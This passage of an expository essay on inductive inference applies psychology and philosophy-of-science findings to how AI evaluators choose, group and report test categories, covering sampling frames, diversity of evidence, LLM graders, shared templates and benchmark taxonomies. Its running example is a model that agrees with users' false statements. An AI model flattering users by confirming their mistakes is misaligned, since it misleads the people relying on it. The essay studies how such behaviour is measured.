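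Other work suggests that the effect is real but easily disrupted. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell, in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, found little sign of it when adults saw the examples in separate situations, even when there were five. Children in *Spotting Dalmatians* also kept to the meaning "dog" after seeing only Dalmatians, unless they were learning other words that contrasted at the narrower level. In *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011), children who knew more about the categories showed the effect less, which is the hardest finding for the Bayesian account to explain. If anything, the account predicts that a learner who knows how many kinds of dog there are should find three Dalmatians more suspicious.

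Most of these experiments vary the number or presentation of the examples and leave people to assume how they were chosen. A more direct test varies who supplies the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum had also reported that people generalised more narrowly from an example when a knowledgeable teacher supplied it than when the source lacked that knowledge. Lewis and Frank repeated this test in five experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and found the same difference in the combined results, though it was smaller than in the original study.

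The calculation is correct whenever its assumptions about how someone chose the examples are true. Evaluators can be much less certain that readers will do the calculation unprompted.

### What the evaluator could not have seen

Examples can also be similar because the way they were chosen excluded anything different. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) study this in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* by giving people identical examples with different *sampling frames*, which are restrictions on what could enter the sample. A category frame admits only members of one category, whether or not they have the property. A property frame admits only things with the property, whatever their category.

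In the first experiment, 100 students imagined that they were scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood". Half were told that the expedition had time to sample only small birds (the category frame), and half that it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium (the property frame). They then estimated how many out of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium blood. Estimates were lower under the property frame. If owls and mice had plaxium blood, some should have appeared in that sample, so their absence was evidence that they lacked it. Their absence was not evidence under the category frame, because the expedition had sampled only small birds.

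The researchers also told some students about five other animals *without* plaxium blood. This greatly lowered estimates under the category frame, but there was no clear evidence of a change under the property frame, where students already had reason to doubt that other animals had plaxium blood.

The number of examples mattered too. In a second experiment, 225 people learned about rocks on an imaginary planet. Some were told that only small rocks could fit into a robot's claw, and others that the robot had found the rocks with a camera that detected plaxium (the property frame). The frames made no clear difference after two small rocks, which could easily be chance, but after six and after twelve the property frame led to much narrower conclusions.

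By the same logic, the absence of a category should count for less when that category is rare anyway. Suppose an evaluator uses a property frame, collecting ten complaints from users whose mistakes the model agreed with, and all ten are about advice. If half of users' requests were about advice and half about coding, and the behaviour led to complaints equally often in both, the chance of all ten being about advice would be about 1 in 1,000. If only 5% of requests were about coding, the chance would be about 60%, so the missing coding complaints would hardly matter.

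People seem to find this step difficult. Hayes and colleagues told 789 people whether large rocks were common or rare on the planet. People generalised more to large rocks when these were rare, but the effect of the frames did not clearly change as predicted. Three similar experiments had the same outcome. The researchers still conclude from this experiment and a fourth that base rates influence the effect of the frames. An evaluator who reports on complaints or usage logs should therefore state how common each category is, rather than expect readers to allow for it.

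### One report, several possible meanings

The table shows four ways a report could come to name only medical and nutrition advice, with the chance of that report under each hypothesis.

| What the evaluator did | Chance if "advice only" | Chance if "all six" | Odds for "advice only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked two of the six at random and tested only those | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1 to 1 |
| Tested all six and showed two at random from those with the behaviour | 1/3 | 1/15 | 5 to 1 |
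| Tested all six and showed the two with the highest rates | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Picked four at random, tested them and left out any clean ones | 1/5 | 0 | "All six" is impossible |

(The third row assumes that medical and nutrition advice would have the highest rates under both hypotheses.)

*Categories fixed before testing.* This method, in the first row, comes closest to weak sampling. Two positive results in health advice leave it as uncertain as before whether the behaviour extends to coding, and the evaluator should say so. A fixed list is useful mainly because it can produce negative results, such as one in Python, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose the categories at random to get them. But if the evaluator fixed the list after a pilot run had already found the behaviour in medical advice, that category was included because of its result, even if the test plan was written before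 the main test.

*Categories shown because the behaviour appeared there.* A report on a newly discovered behaviour often starts with examples of it. This is reasonable if the claim is only that the behaviour exists, but it can mislead readers who use the examples to judge how far the behaviour extends. The size principle applies if the evaluator drew the examples at random from the positive categories. But report writers tend to pick the most striking examples, and the third row shows that these may give no information about the boundary. An evaluator who instead picked the *least* similar positive categories would never show medical and nutrition advice under either hypothesis, because even within advice, nutrition and legal advice are less alike. Seeing the pair would then suggest that the behaviour was confined to health. Readers therefore need to know the rule used to choose the examples.

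In the last row, the evaluator has evidence that the behaviour does not extend to all six categories, but leaves the clean categories out of the report. A reader who assumes that the evaluator tested only two categories will stay at even odds. Leaving out clean categories also raises the average. If a report on Model A includes only categories with a rate of at least 10%, it will list medical, nutrition and legal advice, which average 26%, while the average over all six categories is 15%.

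Leaving out clean categories can even make chance variation look like a pattern. Suppose Model B agrees with mistakes 10% of the time in every category. If the evaluator asks 20 questions in each, any one category has about a 13% chance of showing a rate of 20% or more, and at least one of the six is more likely than not to do so. Reporting only that category would make the problem look specific to, say, SQL, but a second test would probably find a rate near 10%. Researchers can make this kind of selection visible by reporting results for both selected and pre-registered questions, as some have done with misalignment rates.

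### What a reader needs to know

To draw the right inference, a reader first needs the full list of categories the evaluator tested, with the result and number of items for each, including those where it didn't find the behaviour. Even the number of categories tested helps. If the report in the last row had said only that the evaluator tested four categories and found the behaviour in two, the reader could have ruled out "all six", but would still need the names to work out where the behaviour stops.

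The evaluator should also say how they chose the categories and whether they had seen any results before choosing, including pilot runs or other people's reports about the model. If the report presents only some of the positive categories, it should give the rule for picking them. It should state the threshold for counting a category as positive and whether the evaluator set it before seeing the rates, because an evaluator who sets it afterwards can move a category between the positive and negative lists.

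Readers need to know which categories had no chance of appearing, for example because the evaluator had no legal experts to score answers or no access to the tools that coding tasks require. Otherwise, they will tend to assume that the behaviour doesn't occur in the missing categories. If the sample comes from complaints or usage logs, they also need to know roughly what share of requests each category receives.

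Readers can use information about how examples were chosen even if they learn it late. In *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024), people saw a set of examples under one sampling frame, then learned that the frame was wrong and revised their conclusions to fit the correct one. Those experiments used familiar animals. In a 2022 study by Ransom and others, which used unfamiliar materials such as the rocks on the imaginary planet, a frame had much less effect when people learned of it after seeing the examples. Neither study involved reports on AI systems, whose test categories may be as unfamiliar to many readers as those rocks, so it is safer to explain the choice of categories before the results than in an appendix.

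## When diverse examples do not strengthen a conclusion

Under both the similarity-coverage model and the Bayesian accounts, diverse examples support a claim about a whole population better than similar ones do. Most of the students in the experiments also preferred diverse examples, but many of them knew little about the animals in question. People who know the animals well often prefer the similar examples, and their reasons affect what an evaluator can conclude from two dissimilar test categories.

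### People who know the categories well

In a 1997 study, López and colleagues compared University of Michigan students with the Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of Guatemala and depend on its plants and animals. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes the method. Each person sorted cards naming local mammals into groups, then merged and split the groups to form a hierarchy. The researchers used these hierarchies to measure how similar each population considered any two animals. They then described two new diseases, one affecting a similar pair of animals and the other a dissimilar pair, and asked which disease all the other mammals on an island would have. For example, the students chose between a disease affecting wolves and coyotes and one affecting wolves and deer.

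The students chose the disease of the more diverse pair 96% of the time. The Itza' chose it only 35% of the time, which is reliably below chance. (A later account by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, gives 38%.)

The Itza' answered the questions about similarity and typicality just as the students did, so they were not simply unwilling to reason about imaginary diseases. They also understood the value of a varied sample. When asked how they would check several bags of corn before buying them, they chose to see one cob from each of two bags rather than two from the same bag.

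Their explanations were mostly ecological. One woman had to choose between a disease of rats and mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She chose the first because rats and mice are close companions and could pass it on themselves, whereas tapirs and squirrels had probably caught theirs only because a bat bit them. In other cases, the pair sorted as more similar lived in more different habitats, so someone who chose that pair may still have been looking for diversity, but in habitat.

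The difference could still have been cultural, so Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, studied three kinds of American tree experts. They told the experts about two new diseases, each affecting a different pair of trees, and asked which disease would affect more other kinds of trees. Coley, Medin and colleagues report that taxonomists chose the disease affecting the more diverse pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and parks maintenance workers only 27%. All had worked with trees for at least ten years, so neither Maya culture nor the amount of knowledge can fully explain who relies on diversity.

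The kind of knowledge may matter more. In one question, the maintenance workers chose between a disease that affects white pine and weeping willow and one that affects two species of birch. Almost all of them chose the birch disease, often explaining that birches are common and catch diseases easily, which gives a disease more chances to spread. Removing diseased trees is part of their job, so they had good reason to think about how diseases spread.

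Experts may also fall back on general similarity when they have no time to think of something more specific. Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which musicians and people without musical training rated arguments that composers used an unnamed technique. When everyone had to wait 15 seconds before answering, the untrained group gave an average rating of 4.45 out of 7 to the arguments that should be stronger based on similarity and coverage, and 2.80 to the others. The musicians' averages were 4.18 and 3.53, which did not differ reliably. One musician explained that Mozart and Bon Jovi are quite alike because both use strong beats. But when other musicians had to answer quickly, their averages were 4.24 and 3.02, a reliable difference. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the lack of a clear difference among the unhurried musicians is weak evidence.

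Defenders of the diversity principle reply that other knowledge overrides it in these cases without refuting it. The corn question supports this reply, since the Itza' did use the principle when they had no reason to expect particular differences between the bags. However, the reply also limits the principle to cases where people know little about what causes the property. Evaluators often know little about what causes a newly discovered behaviour, so choosing test categories with diverse subjects is a reasonable start. It becomes less reasonable as they learn what triggers the behaviour.

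### Dissimilar examples with something in common

The students could also be led to prefer less diverse examples. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, Medin, Coley and colleagues propose that people assume an argument's premises are relevant to its conclusion and look for what makes them relevant. Someone who hears that skunks have an unnamed property may think of stripes or a strong smell. Stripes seem more likely to be involved if the conclusion is about zebras, and smell seems more likely if it is about onions. The theory predicts that two dissimilar examples will support a broad conclusion poorly if they share an obvious feature or if one could have passed the property to the other.

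To test the theory, the researchers asked students in the United States, Australia and Belgium to rate arguments from 1 to 9. The table gives four of the results. In each row, separate raters had judged the pair on the left more similar.

| Conclusion | More similar pair | Rating | Less similar pair | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | Sparrows and dogs | 5.88 | Sparrows and seeds | 3.65 |
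| Starlings | Horses and ants | 4.17 | Horses and grass | 3.06 |
| Toucans | Camels and rhinos | 4.44 | Camels and desert rats | 2.94 |
| All mammals | Chimpanzees and cows | 4.71 | Chimpanzees and dolphins | 6.38 |

Sparrows eat seeds, so a property that sparrows and seeds share may have passed from one to the other. That would give no reason to expect the property in every living thing. Camels and desert rats both live in deserts, so a property they share may be an adaptation to dry places. The last row goes against the theory's prediction.

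The average effects were much smaller than those in the first three rows. Pairs with a causal link averaged 3.89, compared with 4.10 for the more similar pairs without one. Pairs with an obvious shared feature averaged 4.37, compared with 4.70. Both differences were statistically significant, but they were only 0.21 and 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

The theory also predicts that extra premises can weaken an argument by drawing attention to what they share. Students found the argument from poison ivy to dandelions weaker when it also mentioned poison oak and poison sumac, and such additions lowered the average rating from 5.17 to 4.63. The theory predicts the same effect for causally linked premises, but adding one, such as mosquitoes to an argument from humans to oaks, raised the average from 3.79 to 4.19. Students may not have noticed the causal link, since few mentioned it.

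A later British retest cast doubt on the results about shared features. Pairs with a shared feature are exceptions to the diversity effect only if they are the more diverse ones. Medin and colleagues had checked this with 20 research assistants in Belgium, most of whom judged penguins and eagles to be more alike than penguins and polar bears. In the retest, 72 people judged how likely it was that all animals shared a property, and 45 others rated the similarity of the pairs. The likelihood judgements followed the earlier pattern, averaging 51.8% for pairs that were close in biological classification and 44.7% for pairs that were further apart but shared an obvious feature. But in all seven comparisons, people rated the pair with the shared feature as more similar, including penguins and polar bears. Across the 13 pairs, the correlation between similarity and the strength of the argument was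 −.86, so people had favoured the more diverse examples.

The retest removes much of the support for the claim that an obvious shared feature can override diversity, but it does not affect the causal cases, such as sparrows and seeds. It also shows that judgements of diversity depend heavily on how similarity is measured. A biologist would still group penguins with eagles. Similarly, an evaluator who compares test categories only by subject may rate two as very different even though they share a feature that strongly affects the model's behaviour.

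### What people believe about the property

If people override similarity because they have a cause in mind, their beliefs about a property should determine how they generalise it. In an experiment reported by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, commercial fishermen and students saw pairs of sea creatures that shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and said which other creatures would have it too. The students relied on similarity in both cases. The fishermen did so for the property, but they were especially likely to extend the disease to creatures that ate the affected ones. They were not especially likely to extend it to creatures that the affected ones ate. This makes sense if an animal can catch a disease by eating an infected one.

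Whether people show the diversity effect can also depend on their beliefs about the property. Lawson and Wolfe, in *The Inductive Benefit of Being Far Out*, describe a 2011 study by Feeney and Heit that prompted people to think of particular kinds of property. People showed the effect after thinking of a property that many animals could share, such as being warm-blooded, but not after thinking of a more specific one, such as living in water.

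The diversity effect can depend on factors unrelated to the evidence, such as how far apart the examples appear on a screen. Lawson and Wolfe showed students three animals that shared a property, spaced about 1 cm or 10 cm apart. When the conclusion was about another animal of the same general kind, such as another bird, students found diverse examples more convincing than similar ones only at the wider spacing. This held for both pictures and written names.

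Results for children are mixed. In his review *When Diverse Evidence is (and isn't) Inductively Privileged*, Lawson (2014) notes that children usually show no diversity effect on the standard questions about animals until after the age of seven. Younger children can do better with other materials, as they did with the dolls and hats. In another study, five-year-olds heard about one child who had played with several kinds of ball and another who had played only with footballs. The five-year-olds expected the first child to choose a new kind of ball.

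Children may fail to favour diverse evidence because the standard task demands too much of them at once. Lawson told 32 five-year-olds about two invented properties, one shared by three different kinds of fish and the other by three goldfish, and asked which property a shark would have. The children favoured the diverse set's property when they saw the fish one at a time, but chose at chance when they saw them all together. Adults favoured it in both conditions. When asked about a crab, the children showed no consistent preference in either condition.

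Another explanation is that children don't expect diversity to matter for every property. Noyes and Christie (2016), in *Children Prefer Diverse Samples For Inductive Reasoning In The Social Domain*, asked 65 children aged five to seven to choose which samples to learn from, much as an evaluator chooses test categories. The children ignored diversity when learning about animal biology, but chose diverse samples of people when learning which toys people liked. Young children therefore seem able to use diversity, but may do so only where they expect individuals to differ in ways that matter.

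### Whether varied evidence should count for more

These experiments show when people find diverse evidence convincing, while philosophers of science have asked whether they should. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) defines the thesis as the claim that more varied supporting evidence confirms a hypothesis more than less varied evidence does. The thesis normally assumes that everything else is equal.

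Paul Horwich gave a Bayesian version of Hempel's argument for varied experiments, in which varied results count for more because they are improbable under more of the plausible rival hypotheses. For example, finding the behaviour in both medical advice and Python is improbable if the model shows it only when giving advice. But this advantage depends on which rivals are plausible. If the main rival also predicts the behaviour in both medical advice and Python, finding it there is no stronger evidence against that rival than finding it in two similar categories.

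The thesis can also fail when the evaluator isn't sure the measurements are reliable. Bovens and Hartmann showed this with a Bayesian model in which an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results. In their model, two positive results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one positive result from each of two independent instruments.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An evaluator wants to know whether a model agrees with users' mistakes in medical advice and in Python. Suppose the model does so in both categories or in neither, with equal probability. The evaluator uses language models as graders to read the answers and report whether the behaviour is present in each category. Any grader has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it is always right. An unsound grader has a 20% chance of reporting the behaviour each time,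 whether or not it is present. The evaluator receives a positive report for each category.

If the same grader produced both reports, the chance of two positives is .2 + .8 × .2² = .232 when the behaviour is present and .8 × .2² = .032 when it is absent. The odds are therefore 7.25 to 1 that it is present, a probability of 88%.

If a different grader handled each category, the chance of each positive would be .2 + .8 × .2 = .36 when the behaviour is present and .8 × .2 = .16 when it is absent. After two positives, the odds that the behaviour is present would be (.36 / .16)², or about 5.1 to 1, a probability of only 84%.

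Two positives from the same grader support the conclusion more strongly than one from each of two graders, because the second positive is also evidence that the grader is sound. A grader that gave positives at random 20% of the time would seldom give two in a row. The probability that the repeated grader is sound therefore rises from 20% to 38% after the first positive and to 76% after the second. With two graders, the probability that each one is sound reaches only 46%.

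In this simplified version, the single grader is better only when the product of two probabilities is more than one half: the chance that a grader is unsound and the chance that an unsound grader gives a negative report. Here the product is .8 × .8 = .64. An evaluator who thinks each grader is at least 50% likely to be sound should therefore still use two.

The result also depends on the assumption that an unsound grader reports at random. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) objects to this assumption and treats unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. The table gives the probability that the behaviour is present after two positive reports, assuming that 20% of unsound graders always report the behaviour and the rest never do.

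| How an unsound grader behaves | Same grader twice | Two separate graders |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the behaviour at random, 20% of the time | 88% | 84% |
| Always gives the same answer, which is positive for 20% of unsound graders | 69% | 84% |

When bias is systematic, a second report from the same grader leaves the probability at 69%, where it was after the first report, because a biased grader was bound to give the same result again. Varied sources are clearly better here, which supports the thesis.

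Even with Claveau's change, the thesis does not always hold. *The variety-of-evidence thesis* (2017) allows two sources to be partly independent and finds that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) questions another assumption of the earlier models, that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. It allows reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to favour one answer without always giving it. This is closer to real graders, which may report a behaviour too often but still report it more often when it is present.

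Systematic bias is probably a bigger worry than random error for most evaluators. They can reduce random error by testing more items, as long as the errors on different items are independent. But a grader that mistakes politeness for agreement will keep making that error, whether the items involve medical advice or Python.

### Distant categories with a hidden shared cause

Two test categories can share more than a grader. Suppose the evaluator writes all the medical and Python questions from one template, in which the user states something false, claims to be an expert and asks the model to confirm it. The two subjects are dissimilar and together cover the population well. But the model may agree only because the user claims to be an expert. The results in the two categories would then match because of the template, and the model would not agree with the same false statements in ordinary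 questions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the behaviour is equally likely to be general or not. If it is general, it will appear in every category tested. If it isn't, there is a 20% chance that the template alone will produce it in every category. Finding it in both medical advice and Python gives odds of 5 to 1 that it is general, or a probability of 83%. Adding legal advice and poetry with the same template would raise the coverage, but the probability would stay at 83%.

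Now suppose the evaluator uses a different template for each of the two categories, and each template has an independent 20% chance of producing the behaviour. The chance that both do so is 4%, so two positive results give odds of 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Here a second template is more useful than any number of extra subjects.

If an evaluator uses a different template for each subject, and the model agrees with mistakes in medical advice but not in Python, the evaluator can't tell whether the subject or the template made the difference. It is better to use both templates in both subjects, even if this means dividing 200 questions into four groups of 50. If the behaviour then appears in both subjects but with only one template, the template is the likely cause. If it appears with both templates but only in medical advice, the subject is the likely cause.

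A shared template can also hide a behaviour. If every question includes an instruction to check the user's claim carefully, the model may correct mistakes that it would accept in ordinary use. Not seeing the behaviour in any of the six categories would then be weak evidence that it is absent.

Evaluators can't vary everything, so they have to decide which shared causes are plausible, much as the fishermen considered how a disease might spread. Likely causes include the template, the grader, the question writer and any standing instructions the model received. People can easily notice that penguins and polar bears both live in the cold, but someone who reads only that a model failed on "medical advice" and "Python" can't tell that both sets of questions came from the same template. Evaluators should therefore report what the test categories had in common as well as how they differed.

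## Defining the population and dividing it into categories

The running example began with six categories already in place. A real evaluator has to create the categories, and how they do it can change a model's average score and even which of two models looks better.

### Decisions to make before choosing test categories

The evaluator should first decide what claim the test should support, because claims about an average, a worst category, a boundary and a ranking need different evidence. The evaluator should then define the target population. "Requests to our chatbot" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether to include requests in French or requests sent automatically by other software. "Requests typed in English by the chatbot's customers this year, in which the customer states something false" is specific enough for two people to agree on whether most requests belong to the population.

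It makes sense to divide the population only after defining it. Every request needs a category, even if some go under "other", and the evaluator needs a rule for requests that fit two categories, such as a question about medical software. Finally, the evaluator decides how narrow to make the categories, for example whether "medical advice" should be one category or twenty.

An evaluator who skips these steps and adopts a benchmark's categories also adopts its population, which may be narrower than its name suggests. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) describe a search tool that retrieves items relevant to a given use from about 70,000 in more than 20 benchmark suites. They searched for items on writing a function in six programming languages. A language model judged 87% of the retrieved items relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A "code generation" score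 from these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model writes Go. The judge's ratings agreed only loosely with those of human annotators, so the percentages are uncertain, but a plain keyword search showed the same trends.

### Covering a concept and covering conditions of use

Diddee and colleagues treat the shortage of Go items as a problem of *content validity*, which is how fully a test's items represent what it is meant to measure. In the running example, the test is meant to measure whether a model agrees with a user's mistake. A user can state the mistake outright, take it for granted in a question, or repeat it after the model has corrected it. A test that contained only outright statements would have low content validity, however many subjects it covered.

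Covering the conditions of use is a separate task. These conditions include conversation length, the user's language, the model's standing instructions and how often each subject comes up. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call a test's relevance to real-world settings *ecological validity*.

A test can cover a concept well and the conditions of use badly, or the reverse. If an evaluator writes items for every way of stating a mistake but puts each in a single short message, the test covers the concept but misses the long conversations in which many users would make their mistakes. A random sample of last month's requests would cover the conditions much better, but might contain no mistakes about drug doses. Which test is better depends on whether the claim is about the model's average behaviour or its behaviour in the worst category.

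Questions borrowed from an exam can miss part of the concept being tested. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

### How 445 benchmarks defined and sampled what they measured

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its creators defined that concept, and how they chose its test items.

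Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability or behaviour they measured, but around half of the definitions were contested. For example, people define "harmlessness" in different ways. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the definition had several parts, so a test could easily miss some of them.

The table shows how the creators selected items. Many used more than one method.

| Method | Used at least in part | Only method used |
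|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the space of possible items and pick from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep items from a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: define the space and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience: take a dataset that is easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

(The review describes the 27.0% for convenience sampling once as the total and once as an addition to the 12.3%.)

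Targeted sampling suits an evaluator who wants to cover every part of a concept. Random sampling is better for estimating an average, but far fewer benchmarks used it than used targeted sampling. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the test.

The reviewers nevertheless found the papers' claims consistent with the scope of their definitions in 435 of 453 judgements. Papers therefore seem rarely to claim more than their definitions allow, and the test items match the definitions less well than the claims do. These figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review.

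### Categories made by people

*Expert taxonomies and exam subjects.* Teachers and examiners have divided many fields into topics, and readers know what the names mean. The MATH benchmark, for instance, has topics chosen by hand. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite an analysis in which a model scored 54% on MATH overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics, so the topics clearly captured something relevant to its results. But exam boards chose their subjects for teaching people, and those subjects leave out much of what users ask a chatbot for, such as help with an awkward email.

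*Law and policy.* *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) tests safety using risk categories from 16 company policies and eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China. The list has four levels, from 4 broad categories to 314 specific ones, and anyone can check the categories against the documents. It is a good basis for a claim about how a model handles the risks that regulators and companies name, but not for one about all harmful behaviour, since a harm that no policy mentions has no category. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which explains how the list was compiled, notes that many of the government policies had yet to take full effect and that the list would need updating.

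Evaluators can also start from records of what people ask AI systems to do. Diddee and colleagues took examples from Clio, a collection of real-world AI uses, and turned them into searches such as "tips for winter gardening". Their judge model rated 56% of the retrieved items as relevant to these everyday uses, compared with 89% for exam subjects. The comparison favours exam subjects because the database contained the exams they came from, and specific requests may also be harder to match. Still, the result suggests that evaluators who build a test from existing benchmarks will struggle to cover everyday use.

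Usage records show what people ask for now, which may change as the model improves, and they contain few examples of rare but serious requests. They also don't come sorted into categories. *Knoll* (2025), which describes a system for giving chatbots extra knowledge, used an algorithm to sort queries from the system's users into 39 groups.

### Categories made by an algorithm

The usual procedure for making machine-defined categories has three steps:

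1. *Embed* the items. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. *Cluster* them. An algorithm puts items with similar lists into the same group.
3. *Label* the clusters. A language model, or a person, reads examples from each group and gives it a name.

In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a version of this on 9,523 items from five benchmarks. They first asked a language model to name the skills that each item required, then embedded the 13,276 different skill names and clustered them into 100 groups. Three annotators judged whether 780 items needed the skills of their assigned groups, and a majority agreed for 83.6% of them. A judge model rated the skills almost as clear as the Common Core, a set of mathematics standards for American schools (4.07 against 4.14). So an algorithm can produce categories that people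 largely recognise, but the procedure has three weaknesses.

Clusters depend on what the embedding model treats as similar and on the text it receives. An embedding of the question's subject may group two medical questions even if one tests memory and the other tests arithmetic. Arda and colleagues repeated their labelling on 2,470 items, and two runs with the same instructions produced skill names that overlapped by .73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the labelling model was also given the solution, the overlap was only .37. A second model, comparing the names produced with and without the solutions, did not favour either set of names overall, so the evaluator has no obvious reason to choose one.

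*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found some clustering in every benchmark it examined, but the groups ranged from sharply separate to diffuse. *EvalTree* (2025) handles this variation by trying every number of clusters from two up to a maximum and keeping the division with the best silhouette score, which measures how close items are to their own cluster compared with the next nearest one. It then divides each cluster again to build a tree. *EvalTree* applied this method to exam-style benchmarks and sets of chatbot conversations.

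However, Arda and colleagues found that a good silhouette score did not mean useful clusters. Of the three clustering methods they compared, the one that best predicted models' answers had the lowest score. The number of clusters also made almost no difference, with prediction accuracy staying between .716 and .721 for anything from 50 to 500 clusters, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose 100 partly because the groups were easier to interpret, which is reasonable, though the data did not require that number.

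A cluster may contain items that its name doesn't describe, or it may have no good name. One of the largest clusters in *SkillEval*, with 1,880 items, is called "Truthfulness of Nested Statements". It includes puzzles about who is lying, as the name suggests, but also questions about what caused an event. A reader who saw only a model's score for this cluster would misjudge what the model could do.

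One compromise is to start with human-defined categories and let the algorithm subdivide each one. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with seven existing categories. If one of the smaller groups is hard to name, the evaluator can still say which of the seven it belongs to.

### Groups based on results or a model's features

Evaluators can also group items by which models fail on them. In *FailureScope*, a preprint from the company Patronus AI, Saban (2026) started with 1,253 items that at least one leading model had failed. Each item had a text embedding and a record of which of 18 models passed it. Saban combined the two using different weights and clustered the items for each weighting.

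| Weight on text | Groups | Groups that mix benchmarks | Items left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (results only) | 16 | 81% | 20% |
| .1 | 25 | 87% | 3% |
| .3 | 14 | 79% | 24% |
| .5 | 12 | 67% | 26% |
| .7 | 8 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 40% | 45% |

Different versions of the grouping sorted the same items into anywhere from 8 to 25 groups. Groups based mainly on results put general-knowledge questions together with Python problems, despite their different subject matter. Saban preferred the version with 25 groups, which left out the fewest items, although three other versions had better silhouette scores. About 55% of the pass or fail results were missing, and Saban filled them in with each model's average, so some of the apparent patterns may be artificial.

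Grouping by results also risks circular reasoning. If an evaluator groups together the items a model fails, the model is bound to score badly on that group. Saban avoided this by rebuilding the groups without the model under test.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, grouped questions by patterns of difficulty instead. They trained a series of models of increasing size, had each one answer every question 100 times, and clustered questions whose success rates rose in similar ways. The choice of algorithm mattered here too, since two standard algorithms merged questions that the researchers' own version separated. The groups helped them predict a much larger model's scores on eight benchmarks, with an average error of 1.55%. But a group might contain the questions that medium-sized models start to get right, whatever their subject, so an evaluator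 can't use these groups to test whether a behaviour extends from medical to legal advice.

A third approach uses a model's internal activity. Bohacek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. They measured how strongly the items in ten benchmarks activated each feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmarks missed 314 features entirely, including one for the assistant explaining why it needs more information. An evaluator interested in how a chatbot treats its users might never have thought of that category.

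Even so, these categories depend on the tool. The Llama dictionary has more than 45,000 features, and one for another model, Gemma 2 2B, has more than 16,000. One has a feature for "explaining time requirements and duration", while the other has only the broader "dates and numeric sequences". Some names also need checking. The model can't process images, so a feature labelled "image contrast adjustments" turned out to respond to text such as photo-editing tutorials. The list also can't include concepts that the model doesn't represent. Different models may divide the same material differently, as Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* for two models and one set of mathematics problems. Comparing two models therefore still requires categories that apply to both.

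### How fine the division should be

Splitting or merging categories can change a model's average even when its answers stay the same. The table uses the invented rates given earlier for Models A and B, with an equal number of items in each of the original six categories and equal weight for every category in a division.

| Division | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Six categories | 15% | 10% |
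| Python and SQL merged into "coding" | 17.6% | 10% |
| Medical, nutrition and legal merged into "advice" | 9.5% | 10% |
| Both merged | 12% | 10% |

When the three kinds of advice are merged into one category, Model A's rate for that category is 26%, the average of 30%, 28% and 20%. Advice now makes up a quarter of the total instead of half, so Model A's average falls to 9.5%, and it appears to agree with mistakes slightly less often than Model B.

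The evaluator can prevent this by weighting the parts of the population before dividing it into categories. If advice makes up half the population, it should keep half the weight whether it is one category or three, and Model A's average will stay at 15%. Pooling all the items doesn't solve the problem, because each category then counts in proportion to how many items someone happened to write for it. In *SkillEval*, one of the five benchmarks supplied 61% of the items held out for checking predictions. Arda and colleagues warn that a good pooled score can hide poor predictions for individual benchmarks.

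Splitting a category also changes coverage. Medical advice and Python had a coverage of .72 for the original six categories. If the evaluator splits poetry into haiku, sonnets and free verse, each as unlike the tested categories as poetry was, coverage drops to .59. It drops because poetry, which the test represents badly, now counts three times, even though the test is no worse than before. The same weights would fix this too.

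Very fine categories also leave few items in each. An evaluator with 600 questions could ask 100 in each of six categories, but fewer than two on average in each of the 314 risk categories from *AIR-Bench 2024*. In *SkillEval*, 36% of the 100 groups had fewer than ten items. With ten items and a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points. But if the categories are too broad, an average can hide differences as large as those between topics in MATH.

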